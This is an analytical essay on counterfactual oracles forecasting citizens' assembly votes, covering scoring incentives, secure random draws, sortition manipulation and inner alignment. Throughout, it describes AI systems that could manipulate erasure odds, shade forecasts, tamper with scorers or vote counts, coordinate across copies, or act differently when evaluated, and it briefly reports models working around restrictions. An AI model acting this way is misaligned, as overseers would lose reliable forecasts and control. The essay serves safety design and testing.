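An AI has a reason to influence any event that its reward depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at the door of a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door, the robot loses a point if it asks a guest for identification or if staff, who check 1% of guests at random, catch a mistake. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses one for serving a guest without. If only the door points counted, it would give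 wristbands to guests who look old enough. Because the bar points also count, it gives everyone a wristband, which raises its expected score per guest from about 0.50 to 0.99.

### What the oracle gains from an erasure

A counterfactual oracle earns a score only when the draw erases its answer, so its expected reward is

P(*E*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*],

where *E* is the erasure, *F* the result of the vote, *o* the oracle's answer and *S* the scoring rule. If the expected score is positive, the oracle gains when erasures become more likely. If it is negative, the oracle gains when they become rarer.

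Scoring rules that reward the same answers can differ in whether the oracle gains or loses from an erasure. The recipe for scoring rules in Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle paper gives 2*Fo* − *o*², and subtracting *F*² turns this into −(*F* − *o*)². The best answer under both rules is the expected vote. But the oracle loses the *F*² only when an erasure happens, so subtracting it lowers the value of an erasure to the oracle.

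Suppose the oracle expects 54% support for the road charge, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After an erasure, an honest answer earns an average of −5², or −25, under −(*F* − *o*)² and 54², or 2,916, under 2*Fo* − *o*². At a withholding probability of 5%, the expected rewards are −1.25 and 145.8. Doubling the probability doubles both figures, so a more likely erasure lowers the oracle's expected reward under −(*F* − *o*)² and raises it under 2*Fo* − *o*².

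This doesn't matter as long as the oracle can't affect the draw. But if its answer could change the chance of erasure, honesty might no longer be its best strategy. The table compares an honest answer of 54% with a false answer of 61% that either raises the chance of erasure to 10% or lowers it to 1%.

| Scoring rule | Honest answer, 5% chance of erasure | False answer, 10% chance | False answer, 1% chance |
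|---|---|---|---|
| −(*F* − *o*)² | −1.25 | −7.40 | −0.74 |
| 2*Fo* − *o*² | 145.8 | 286.7 | 28.7 |

Under each rule, one of the false answers earns more than the honest one.

If the draw were vulnerable, extra erasures would probably do less damage than missing ones. With extra erasures, the council would lose some forecasts, which it would notice, and gain some reference votes. If the oracle prevented erasures, the council would have a full set of forecasts and no way to check them. This difference favours the scoring rule 2*Fo* − *o*². But under that rule, an erasure gives the oracle an expected score of 70², or 4,900, when it predicts 70% support and only 900 when it predicts 30%. The oracle would therefore gain most from erasures on popular proposals, which would bias the council's record.

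### Paying the oracle for published answers

Designers could try to remove the oracle's interest in the draw by paying it a fixed amount *c* whenever its answer is published. Its expected reward becomes

*c* + P(*E*) × (E[*S* | *E*] − *c*).

The oracle is indifferent to the chance of erasure only if *c* exactly equals the expected score. Under the score −(*F* − *o*)², this requires a penalty of 25 for each published answer, and the designers would have to know how uncertain the oracle is about the vote to set it. If they assume a standard deviation of 4 points and set the penalty at 16, the oracle still prefers publication. If they assume 6 points and set it at 36, the oracle prefers erasure.

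Past votes give only a rough estimate of the right fine. With six erased votes, an estimate of 25 would have a standard error of about 14. The right fine also varies from vote to vote. If it is 9 for a vote on libraries and 41 for the vote on the road charge, a fine of 25 is right on average, but the oracle still gains when the libraries vote is erased instead of the road charge vote.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) uses a simulation to show how exact such compensation has to be. An agent makes petrol cars until people press a button, after which it should make electric ones. It can also lobby to delay the button press or bring it forward. When each electric car was worth 2.0 points, the agent didn't lobby, and the press came after six steps. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. The paper adds that if people chose the value only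 when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby to influence that choice too.

The oracle has its own estimate of its expected score, so the designers might base the payment on that. Under 2*Fo* − *o*², an honest answer *o* implies an expected score of *o*². But if the designers pay *o*² for every published answer, the expected reward for an answer *o* becomes

0.05 × (2 × 54 × *o* − *o*²) + 0.95 × *o*²,

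which keeps rising until *o* reaches 100. The oracle would then forecast unanimous support for everything.

In *'Indifference' methods*, Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by calculating the compensation from the agent's expected future rewards, not from anything it reports. They prove that an agent with this compensation and a correct model of the world pursues its old reward until a planned changeover and its new reward afterwards, without preparing for the new one early. They point out that the compensation isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward.

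*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers rewarding a machine for being shut down, which leaves another gap. If the reward equals what the machine would expect to receive once people can press the off button, the machine may still have a reason to avoid that situation. Similarly, an AI that is indifferent to the result of a draw may still prefer to keep some issues out of it.

Compensation therefore seems useful only as a backup. Putting the draw where the AI can't affect it is safer, and this is also one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's solutions for the robot. They make the points for serving drinks depend on the staff's random identity checks, which the robot can't influence. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

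### When reference results are used to judge the AI

The AI that writes the council's briefings gains nothing from erasures. But if the council will later judge it by how closely its advice matches what residents decide without it, the AI, or the company that sells it, gains when the reference occasions are ones where residents already agree with its advice.

Let *E* be 1 if an issue becomes a reference occasion and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the support the issue would get without the AI. The average over the reference occasions is

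E[*Y* | *E* = 1] = E[*E* × *Y*] / P(*E*) = E[*Y*] + Cov(*E*, *Y*) / P(*E*).

The covariance Cov(*E*, *Y*) is E[*E* × *Y*] − P(*E*) × E[*Y*]. It is positive when popular issues are more likely than unpopular ones to be discussed without the AI. A fair draw makes it zero. The *selection bias*, the error from an unrepresentative choice of occasions, is therefore Cov(*E*, *Y*) / P(*E*).

Suppose half of the city's issues would win 70% support without the AI and half would win 30%, so the true average is 50%. If the council withholds the AI from 30% of the popular issues and 10% of the unpopular ones, P(*E*) is 0.2 and the covariance is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.02. The bias is 0.02 / 0.2, or 10 percentage points, so the reference votes average 60%. Withholding the AI from 3% and 1% of the issues would also give 60%, because the bias depends only on the ratio between the two rates.

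Survey researchers use the same formula for the bias caused by people who don't answer. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, give it as the covariance between people's answers and their propensity to respond, divided by the average propensity. They stress that a high response rate doesn't guarantee an unbiased result, and that the same survey can be badly biased on one question and accurate on another. Similarly, a large number of reference votes doesn't show that the council chose them fairly, and a record that gives the right average turnout could still give the wrong average support.

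More data can make the problem worse, because people become confident in a wrong figure. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official vaccination records. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people would have been, and by May it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points.

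Dividing by P(*E*) also makes the reference average easier to corrupt when the AI is rarely withheld. Suppose someone can raise the chance of withholding the AI by one percentage point for popular issues and lower it by one for unpopular issues. At a withholding probability of 50%, the chances become 51% and 49%, and the reference average rises from 50% to 50.4%. At 5%, the chances become 6% and 4%, and the average rises to 54%. At 2%, it rises to 60%. This is another reason, besides sample size, to withhold the AI often.

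### Where someone could interfere

People, as well as an AI, might interfere. Officials may want the AI's help on a difficult issue, and campaigners may want a particular result. The table lists the main points of attack in the council's scheme, with a safeguard for each.

| Point of attack | Safeguard | Weakness of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the draw | Fix the AI's output first, then draw with public random numbers | Some output, such as answers to members' questions, can't be fixed beforehand |
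| Steering the draw | Commit-and-reveal, then balance checks | The last participant can refuse to reveal, and the checks miss small biases |
| Timing or wording questions | People fix the agenda and wording before the draw | Those people may have taken the AI's advice |
| Shaping who is invited or stays | An independent operator recruits members before the draw | Nobody can verify the opinions that volunteers report |
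| Having inconvenient occasions declared invalid | Rules on exclusions published beforehand | Someone can trigger a rule on purpose |
| Making AI-free occasions go badly | An independent operator runs them, and auditors inspect them | Auditors notice only what they look for |

Someone can interfere with timing without access to the draw. If everyone knows that the withholding probability will rise from 5% to 15% in January, someone who delays the popular issues until then makes them three times as likely to go without the AI. This produces the same false average of 60%. The council can keep the probability constant, or record it for each issue and divide each reference vote's weight by it. Weighting returns the average to 50%, because the votes from January count for a third as much. But it can't correct for questions worded to attract support, so people should settle the wording before the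 draw.

### A draw that nobody can predict or steer

The guarantee about randomly checked cases in Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* depends on the system being unable to predict the draw. Christiano thinks researchers would rarely, if ever, need a cryptographically secure random number generator just to choose training cases. That is reasonable for ordinary machine learning, where nobody is trying to guess the selection. With a contested tax, someone might try, and a secure draw costs little compared with an assembly.

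The simplest protection is to fix the AI's output before the draw. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a new model very often considered that it might be in an evaluation. Such suspicions are less of a problem for the oracle than for ordinary tests, because the oracle answers before anything distinguishes the occasions that the draw will erase from the others. This protection disappears if the council asks practice questions that look different from real ones, or if the computer that runs the draw chooses its numbers in advance.

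The draw also needs to run on a system the AI can't reach. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had sometimes worked around restrictions instead of stopping, so telling the AI to leave the draw alone is a weak safeguard by itself. The council could have an independent operator run the draw, such as a university or an election office, as long as the operator's own systems aren't run by the same AI.

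#### Public random numbers

A *randomness beacon* is a service that regularly publishes random numbers. According to *RANDGENER* (2023), nobody should be able to predict or manipulate a beacon's numbers, and anyone should be able to verify them. The council would announce which beacon it will use, at what time, and how it will convert the number into a decision. For example, it could commit to erasing the forecast if the number published at noon on 1 March is divisible by 20.

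Every detail has to be public in advance, because an official who could choose among five beacons after seeing their numbers would have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of finding at least one that erased the forecast, instead of 5%. Whoever runs the beacon could also see a number before publishing it, so the council may prefer to combine numbers from several sources.

#### Commit-and-reveal

One way to combine them is *commit-and-reveal*. Suppose the council, a newspaper and a university each secretly choose a number from 0 to 19. Each publishes a *commitment*, a coded version that hides the number but would expose any later change to it. Once all three commitments are public, the participants reveal their numbers and add them up, and the council erases the forecast if the total is divisible by 20. If everyone reveals, the result is random as long as at least one participant chose at random.

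However, the last participant to reveal can work out the result before anyone else and refuse to go on. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls waiting for the other number the generic attack on such schemes. It could badly distort the council's record. Suppose the rules respond to a refusal by holding a new draw without the participant who refused, and the newspaper refuses only when the draw has selected an unpopular issue. Unpopular issues then go without the AI only if two draws in a row select them, which has a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%. Popular issues still have a 5% chance. In the example with 70% and 30% support, the reference average becomes

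(5 × 70 + 0.25 × 30) / 5.25, or about 68%.

With twelve votes a year, this would take only about three refusals in ten years, and the newspaper could blame each one on a technical fault. The council would collect about three reference votes instead of six, but a shortfall of that size happens by chance often enough that the council might not suspect anything.

Several designs make refusal harder or less useful. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts* describes a scheme in which participants pay a deposit and lose it if they don't reveal. This works only if the deposit is worth more to them than the result. In *Commit-Reveal²*, Lee and Gee (2025) use one commit-and-reveal round to randomize the order of reveals in the next, so nobody can plan to be last. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, since someone still has to go last. *RANDGENER* is one of a family of schemes with a recovery step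 that lets the others obtain the missing number without the participant who refused. For the council, recovery seems best, because a refusal then doesn't affect the result.

### Who sits in the assemblies

Residents can also manipulate the lottery that chooses an assembly's members, because the quotas depend on what volunteers report about themselves. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 100 people volunteer for a ten-member panel on climate policy. Only four are less concerned about climate change, but the quotas reserve two seats for that group. A concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for the remaining eight seats and has about an 8% chance of being chosen. By claiming to be less concerned, that volunteer would compete with four others for two seats and have a 40% chance.

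Flanigan and colleagues conclude that no selection method can both correct for uneven volunteering and remove this incentive, because the correction requires giving some groups a better chance of selection than others.

The council needs a quota for residents' initial views on the road charge but has no way to check those views. Suppose 450 supporters and 50 opponents volunteer for an assembly of 50, with 25 seats reserved for each side. A supporter who poses as an opponent raises their chance of a seat from about 6% to 49%. If ten supporters do this, they take about four of the opponents' 25 seats on average, and supporters make up 58% of the assembly instead of 50%.

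A larger pool of volunteers makes lying less effective. With twice as many on each side, ten false opponents would take only about two seats. Flanigan and colleagues found in eight real datasets that doubling the pool would substantially reduce the gains from lying if the organisers use a suitable selection algorithm. The widely used *leximin* algorithm makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible but doesn't limit the highest, so a volunteer who falsely claims a rare combination of traits can sometimes raise their chance from zero to certainty. An algorithm that minimises the highest chance prevents this, but it often leaves other volunteers with no chance.

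Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called *Goldilocks*, which minimises

highest chance / average chance + γ × (average chance / lowest chance).

The number γ sets the weight given to the lowest chance. In real datasets, with γ = 1, Goldilocks came close to the best possible values for both the highest and the lowest chance. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) instead choose with equal probability among all the panels that meet the quotas. This makes the panel as unpredictable as the quotas allow, so it is harder to bribe members in advance. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the pool, their method resists false answers about as well as any method can. The method produced panels for 78 of 86 real selection problems, but some volunteers had very low chances of selection.

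Organisers can make the final choice in public by publishing a numbered list of possible panels and picking one with a lottery machine. Volunteers can work out their own chance of selection by counting the panels they are on. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that for a pool of 1,000 people, a list of 10,000 random panels keeps everyone's chance within 2.5 percentage points of its intended value, with 99% certainty. This guarantee is loose for an assembly of 50, where the average chance is only 5%.

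False answers need not spoil the comparison between assisted and AI-free assemblies. If recruitment closes before the council draws the AI-free assemblies, false opponents are equally likely to end up in either kind of assembly.

Dropouts after the draw are more dangerous, because they can differ between the two kinds of assembly. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) treats dropout as a game in which the organisers choose selection probabilities and an opponent chooses who drops out. In its experiments, underestimating the opponent's strength worked better than overestimating it. The method protects the make-up of a panel, but the council can't use it to determine whether residents left by chance or because someone had discouraged them.

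### Invalid and badly run assemblies

Even after a fair draw, someone can change the result by discarding assemblies. Suppose twelve AI-free assemblies of 50 would average 54%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.05. Their results would typically vary by about 13 points. If an official who has seen the votes can find excuses to exclude the two lowest results, the average rises by about 3.6 points, nearly half of the AI's 8-point effect. The excuses might be true, since almost every assembly has some minor problem, such as a late speaker or a faulty microphone.

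The council should publish its grounds for excluding an assembly before the draw, and the person who applies them shouldn't know how the assembly voted. But people can use a precise rule to get an assembly excluded. If one member's use of a chatbot made an assembly invalid, any member could cancel it by using one. The main result should instead include every assembly that votes, and the council should publish a second result without the doubtful ones. An assembly that never votes is a harder case. The council can reconvene it but shouldn't replace it with an AI-assisted one.

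Interference can also make the AI-free assemblies worse without excluding any of them. If the city's AI manages bookings and documents, it could give them worse rooms or late briefings. The selection bias would still be zero because the draw was fair, but the 54% would come from residents who had worse conditions as well as no AI. If the council judges the AI by how much it improves deliberation, both the AI and its supplier would benefit from this.

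The AI should therefore have no part in running the AI-free assemblies, including routine tasks such as booking rooms. An independent operator can run both kinds of assembly to the same written standard, and auditors can compare attendance, hours of discussion and the time members had to read the briefings. The operator might still favour the AI-free assemblies if it expects more work when they prove valuable. Paying it the same amount whatever the results removes the most obvious incentive.

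### What balance checks miss

A *balance check* compares the reference occasions with the others on traits that people recorded before the draw. The council might use early polls to classify each issue as popular or unpopular. If half of all issues are popular, about half of the issues on reference occasions should be too. But with six reference votes, chance alone produces five or six popular issues about 11% of the time, so the council can't treat five out of six as proof of tampering.

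The table shows how often a check would detect tampering if the council limits false alarms to 5%. As before, popular issues would win 70% support and unpopular ones 30%.

| Reference votes | Popular issues withheld 3 times as often (10-point bias) | Popular issues withheld 1.5 times as often (4-point bias) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18% | 5% |
| 12 | 39% | 9% |
| 30 | 80% | 18% |

A 4-point bias is half the size of the AI's effect, but a check based on six reference votes would miss it 95% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 194 reference votes, which would take more than 300 years to collect at the city's original rate.

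A check can also miss bias because it looks at the wrong traits. Koch and Blohm cite a review of surveys in which bias in demographic characteristics didn't predict bias in the answers the researchers cared about. Reference occasions could similarly match the others in cost, district and season but include too many issues on which residents already agreed with the AI. Checking more traits makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated traits and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, a fair draw would fail at least one check 64% of the time. If the council held a new draw whenever a check failed, anyone who disliked the first result would have an excuse to ask for one.

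Auditing the procedure is much more effective than looking for patterns in its results. If the council published its list of issues, the beacon and the rule beforehand, anyone can repeat the calculation and see which issues the council should have decided without the AI. A single discrepancy shows that someone broke the rule, even with only six reference votes. Auditors also need the time-stamped record of the sealed answers, to confirm that the AI's output came before the draw, and a list of every issue the council considered, including those that never entered the draw. They still can't tell from these records why an official put off an issue until the following year.

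## Whether a trained system will behave as the design assumes

A secure draw and a sealed answer protect the council only if the oracle pursues the reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke specified. Their argument describes an ideal system that maximises its expected score in the current round, but engineers can't install that aim directly. They adjust a network's internal numbers, its *parameters*, until its outputs score well in training, and the resulting system may have a different aim.

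In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Evan Hubinger discussed trained models that search for ways to reach a goal, which may differ from the goal their trainers used to select them. Alignment researchers call such a model a *mesa-optimizer*. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the model's goal match the training goal, and *outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a good training goal. Proper scoring rules and random erasure address only outer alignment.

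### Wei Dai's remaining problems

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* lists several problems that random erasure leaves unsolved. One is that when the city changes, the oracle's mistakes may even be malign while it is still adjusting. The guarantee in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* doesn't prevent this, because it ensures that this year's erased votes resemble this year's published ones, whereas the oracle's parameters come from earlier years. With a withholding probability of 5%, the council publishes 19 forecasts on average before the next erased vote provides any correction, which takes about a year and a half at twelve votes a year.

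A second problem is that someone hostile could control the future training signal. The oracle predicts whatever result the scorer will receive, so it must account for the chance that someone will falsify that result. If it assigns a 10% chance to someone changing the official count to 90%, its best answer under the squared-error rule is 0.9 × 54 + 0.1 × 90, or 57.6%. The possibility of tampering is enough to make the forecast wrong for the council's purpose, even if no one changes the count. Wei Dai also considers a case in which the oracle concludes that it is probably inside a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at some chosen moment. Either case is more dangerous when the answer is a long text, because whoever controls the signal could reward a text that serves their interests.

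Approximation may be unsafe too. No oracle can exactly predict a hundred residents who deliberate for six weekends, so it has to use simpler models of them. Wei Dai asks whether such a model might be a human-like agent with non-human values. If the council asked for the assembly's written recommendations, the oracle might imitate how residents argue but misjudge what they care about. The next erased vote would reveal an error in a predicted percentage, but it might not reveal that a forty-page scheme lacks an exemption for carers.

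The remaining item on the list is inner alignment. The designers want a system that minimises its error in the current round, assuming the draw will erase that round. Most of the discussion under Wei Dai's post was about whether training would produce such a system.

### True error and recorded error

Wei Dai argued that the oracle can't cheat if only an automatic scorer sees its answer and the scorer simply measures the distance to the correct result. The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, and that even if it is hard to hack, the operators are still confining a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai replied that this risk seemed much smaller than the risk of letting people see the answer before they produce the result.

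Christiano answered Turner differently. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, changes each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error just measured. It doesn't search for ways to hack the scorer, so Christiano thought the danger was an inner alignment problem. A system that gave itself a perfect score would escape further correction, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way.

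Wei Dai then distinguished the *true error*, the distance between the answer and the real result, from the *recorded error*, the number that the scorer writes down. The two are equal in every round without tampering, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which of them a trained system minimises. At first Wei Dai thought that a system that aimed to minimise the true error would fully meet Turner's objection, but soon withdrew this and added a note to the post saying so, because such a system could also reduce the true error by changing the result. The council needs a system that treats the result as fixed, even if the system could change it. Wei Dai called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent" and wondered whether training could reliably produce one.

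| What the system minimises | Its forecast when it can't tamper | What it would gain from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded error | 54% | A perfect score, by rewriting the scorer's record |
| True error | 54% | A perfect match, by altering the count |
| True error, with the count treated as fixed | 54% | Nothing |

Altering the count would be difficult in a referendum with paper ballots and many witnesses. The distinction matters more when the result is a file on a computer that the AI might be able to access.

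### Goals that extend to later rounds

A system might also sacrifice accuracy in one round to make later rounds easier. Ofer, another participant in the discussion, described a training method that would favour such systems. After each round, it leaves a successful system unchanged and replaces all the parameters of an unsuccessful one with random numbers. Suppose an honest forecaster succeeds in 90% of rounds, while one that uses its published answers to make later votes predictable succeeds in 99%. The honest one lasts 10 rounds on average and the manipulative one lasts 100. Even if random replacement produced ten times as many honest forecasters, each kind would be in use half the time.

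Wei Dai replied that gradient descent works differently, because it responds only to the error in the current round. Suppose the oracle shades its forecast by *k* points to make later votes easier to predict. Its average squared error on an erased round is then

Var(*F*) + *k*²,

where Var(*F*) is the uncertainty in the vote. The slope with respect to *k* is 2*k*, so each update reduces the shading. The oracle answers before the draw, so it can't shade only the forecasts that the council will publish. If each erased round removed a fifth of the shading, 5 points would shrink to about half a point after ten erased rounds. The city, with 0.6 erased votes a year, would wait 17 years for that.

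Ofer conceded the point about gradient descent and later added that the argument didn't seem to apply to learning algorithms commonly used in practice. Ofer still thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms, which keep the systems that survive. Christiano said that most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, on the best performance within each round, but he knew of no mechanical test for this property. He suggested asking whether a given algorithm would be more likely to produce a system that raises its own future rewards.

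Ofer also imagined an oracle that arranges for many copies of itself to run in conditions where answering correctly is easy, so that it is probably one of those copies. Christiano replied that training penalises this behaviour if it appears in training rounds, and Ofer agreed to classify it as an inner alignment problem.

Hubinger was less reassured. He called the general problem *non-myopia* and separated two causes. *Population-based training* runs many systems and keeps those that do best over many rounds, so it rewards far-sighted goals directly. But far-sighted systems could also emerge from ordinary training if they are simpler or easier to find. Wei Dai doubted this, since a system probably has parameters for how far ahead it plans, and gradient descent would keep reducing them. Hubinger answered that in reinforcement learning, a system takes many steps within a round and uses such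 parameters to weigh them against each other. A system that has learned to plan across steps may continue planning past the artificial end of the round. Wei Dai had been thinking of an oracle that gives one answer per round, and the two didn't settle the matter.

For such an oracle, Wei Dai's argument seems right about any far-sightedness that reduces accuracy on erased rounds, but it doesn't cover a far-sighted goal that has not yet changed an answer. The council could also reintroduce Ofer's problem by renewing the contract of whichever supplier forecasts best over several years, because that selects for performance across rounds, whatever training method the suppliers use.

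### Harmful messages from an erased world

An objection raised in Armstrong's 2019 competition for oracle questions would hold even if training worked perfectly. A counterfactual oracle describes a world in which nobody reads its answer. If a harmful AI takes over that world before the outcome is due, an accurate answer describes what the AI does. Suppose a laboratory asks what research report its staff will have written in two years. In the world where the answer is erased, a harmful AI may control the staff's computers by then, and the report will be whatever the AI writes. If the answer is not erased, people read that report now, and it might lead them to build the same AI two years early. If the chance of such a takeover is 1%, there is a 1% chance that the AI wrote the predicted report.

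The AI could also make a deal with the oracle. If the last digits of the oracle's numerical forecast carried a message, the AI would make the forecast come true, or take control of the scorer and award full marks.

But the harmful AI gains nothing in its own world by sending a message, since nobody there reads the oracle's answer. The only AI that benefits is in the world where the draw went the other way. Wei Dai observed that the objection therefore depends on cooperation across possible worlds, which philosophers study through a thought experiment called *counterfactual mugging*. Someone who predicts people reliably tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they ask you for $100. If it lands heads, they give you $10,000, but only if they predicted that you would pay on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you money, yet people disposed to pay do better on average. The harmful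 AI would need a similar disposition to send a message that doesn't benefit it in its own world, while the oracle only has to seek its ordinary reward.

Several oracles could relay a message. If one oracle's answer leads people to build a harmful AI this week, that AI falls within the forecasting period of an oracle that answered last week, and so on back through earlier oracles. The participant who raised the objection proposed that whenever the draw erases an answer about the next *N* days, nobody uses an oracle for *N* days. This would break the relay because no later oracle would answer in the erased world. Erasures are rare, so insurance could compensate the clients. Another participant agreed that a single step would still be possible if a harmful AI arose during those *N* days without any oracle's help.

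The participant had first concluded that nobody should use oracles with long answers. Wei Dai thought this was too strong, since such oracles might still be the best option. Armstrong suggested very short forecasting periods, or a date that no oracle may forecast beyond, but did not know of a clean solution.

A forecast one month ahead poses little risk to the council. Rounded to a whole percentage, it has 101 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. The objection is much stronger against a laboratory that asks for long documents from years in the future.

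### What past data cannot settle

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical records. Its own answers affected none of the recorded outcomes, so many goals fit the records equally well. The oracle might learn to maximise its total accuracy over all future questions, which would give it a reason to attract a rapid stream of easy ones. It might learn to minimise its total error, which would give it a reason to avoid questions. Or it might aim to have been right in hindsight, and so try to make its earlier forecasts come true.

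Erased rounds rule out some of these possibilities. An oracle that forecast the vote after publication would say 60% and miss by 6 points whenever the draw erased its answer. But an oracle that has learned to describe the world in which its answer goes unread could still choose its description for the effect on actual readers. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows that the fight is fictional, but may still pick an answer to impress their friends.

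They call an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores every connection between its answer and the world. They distinguish this from a *causal* oracle, which considers what its answer causes, and an *acausal* oracle, which also considers what its answer is evidence for, such as the answers that copies of it are giving elsewhere. An acausal oracle may therefore manipulate people even if it cares only about the current round.

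Suppose twenty cities use copies of one oracle. Shading a forecast by 3 points adds 9 to that copy's squared error. It also makes the vote in each of the other cities slightly more predictable, which subtracts 1 from the squared error of each copy there. If a copy treats the other forecasts as fixed, it expects shading only to increase its own error by 9. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence of what the other nineteen will choose expects them to shade too, so it expects a net reduction of 19 − 9, or 10. Both kinds of oracle give the same answers on historical records because those outcomes are already fixed.

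Rubi and Johannes hope that training produces causal oracles by default. They also give a reason to expect honest answers. A system that maximises its score must first estimate the probabilities, and under a proper scoring rule, reporting those estimates does equally well with less calculation. They think an oracle concerned only with the current round is more likely than not, but they say that training on historical records doesn't push towards one and that nobody could then test for it. Their point about historical records is compatible with Wei Dai's argument about gradient descent, because shading brings no benefit on those records and so never appears there for training to remove, but it can appear on erased rounds and make answers less accurate.

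### Training on fixed data

Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed dataset, and their rule against feedback applies to choosing between saved versions as well as to training updates. Engineers may not pick whichever version better predicted the last referendum, because that would select for any effect the published forecasts had on the vote. The researchers also separate facts from claims in the data. For example, the dataset records that a named newspaper said "The charge will cost commuters £900 a year", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether this is true. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from imitating the goals of the people who wrote its data.

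Bengio and colleagues call training *consequence-invariant* if swapping the labels on equally likely futures, while leaving the past unchanged, does not change the training. If training favoured predictors whose published answers made a future coin land heads, swapping heads and tails would reverse which predictors it favoured, so it would not be consequence-invariant. The protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper does not analyse. Passing and rejecting a road charge are rarely interchangeable, because the past makes one more likely and each leads to a different future.

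Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A separate safety check, the *guardrail*, withholds any answer whose release the predictor expects to raise the odds of a specified harm too far. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail, using it raises those odds beyond a set limit compared with never answering. The theorem states that

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

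The definition of *R* groups the predictors that random starting parameters can produce into bands with similar training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and *C* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. If *C* is a million, that limit rises to 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

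The proof is a short sum over the bands, so the safety case depends on *C* and *R* being small. Bengio and colleagues argue for this but don't prove it, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either number directly. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail made 100 errors about each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is a poor guide to the size of *R*, because one learned goal could produce all 10,000 errors together.

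The argument also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. A single forecast of 60% instead of 54% could tip a close referendum, so the argument largely doesn't cover the council's main worry. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, data selected to mislead, agents built around the predictor and interactions between several predictors. They measure danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data, so the bound doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The predictor can't start from an existing language model, and they specify what separating facts from claims must achieve but don't supply a finished method.

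Erased rounds keep the oracle up to date, but they let some effects of its forecasts back into training, because last year's published forecasts may have changed this year's voters. Training on fixed data prevents that feedback within a training run, but the predictor grows outdated until the next run. The council could combine the methods by saving erased votes for several years and then training a new predictor on that fixed collection. It would still have to avoid choosing among predictors by how well they had performed in use.

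### Assemblies whose votes people simply count

Most of these problems disappear if residents meet without the AI and people count their votes.

| Problem | People count the votes | An AI predicts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions change | Old votes go out of date | The predictor may also fail in new ways |
| Someone seizes the record | Possible, but a recount can expose it | The mere prospect can distort forecasts |
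| Unsafe approximation | Does not arise | Possible |
| A learned goal differs from the training goal | Does not arise | Possible |
| Messages from an erased world | Do not arise | Possible, mainly in long answers about the distant future |
| Coordination between copies | Does not arise | Possible if copies answer elsewhere |

The problem of learned goals arises again if engineers use the counted votes to train the AI that acts on them. Rewarding the AI for matching the AI-free assemblies' vote might teach it to value the recorded percentage, and it would then gain from changing the record or the residents. The assemblies would still be good evidence of what people want, but the AI might not use that evidence as intended.

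### Tests that could tell the cases apart

Engineers can look for some of these goals by testing the system in situations where different goals lead to different answers. They should keep the results out of training, so that the system doesn't just learn to pass the tests.

- **A faulty scorer.** The engineers give the system evidence that the scorer adds 5 points to every count. A system that minimises recorded error forecasts 59%, while one that minimises true error forecasts 54%.
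- **Different chances of publication.** An oracle that predicts the vote without a forecast always answers 54%. One that predicts the actual vote answers about 55.7% when publication is as likely as not, and 60% when it is certain.
- **A last round.** In a simulated city, shading one forecast makes later votes easier to predict. If the oracle shades its forecast only when more votes will follow, its goal extends beyond the current round.
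- **Copies and strangers.** The engineers tell the oracle that other cities use either copies of it or an unrelated model with the same average forecasts. An oracle that shades its answer only for copies is probably treating its own choice as evidence of theirs.

A system that suspects it is being evaluated, like the model in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, could give the answer its examiners want. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence than failing them. Wei Dai thought that distinguishing between goals that produce identical behaviour would require examining a model's internal workings.

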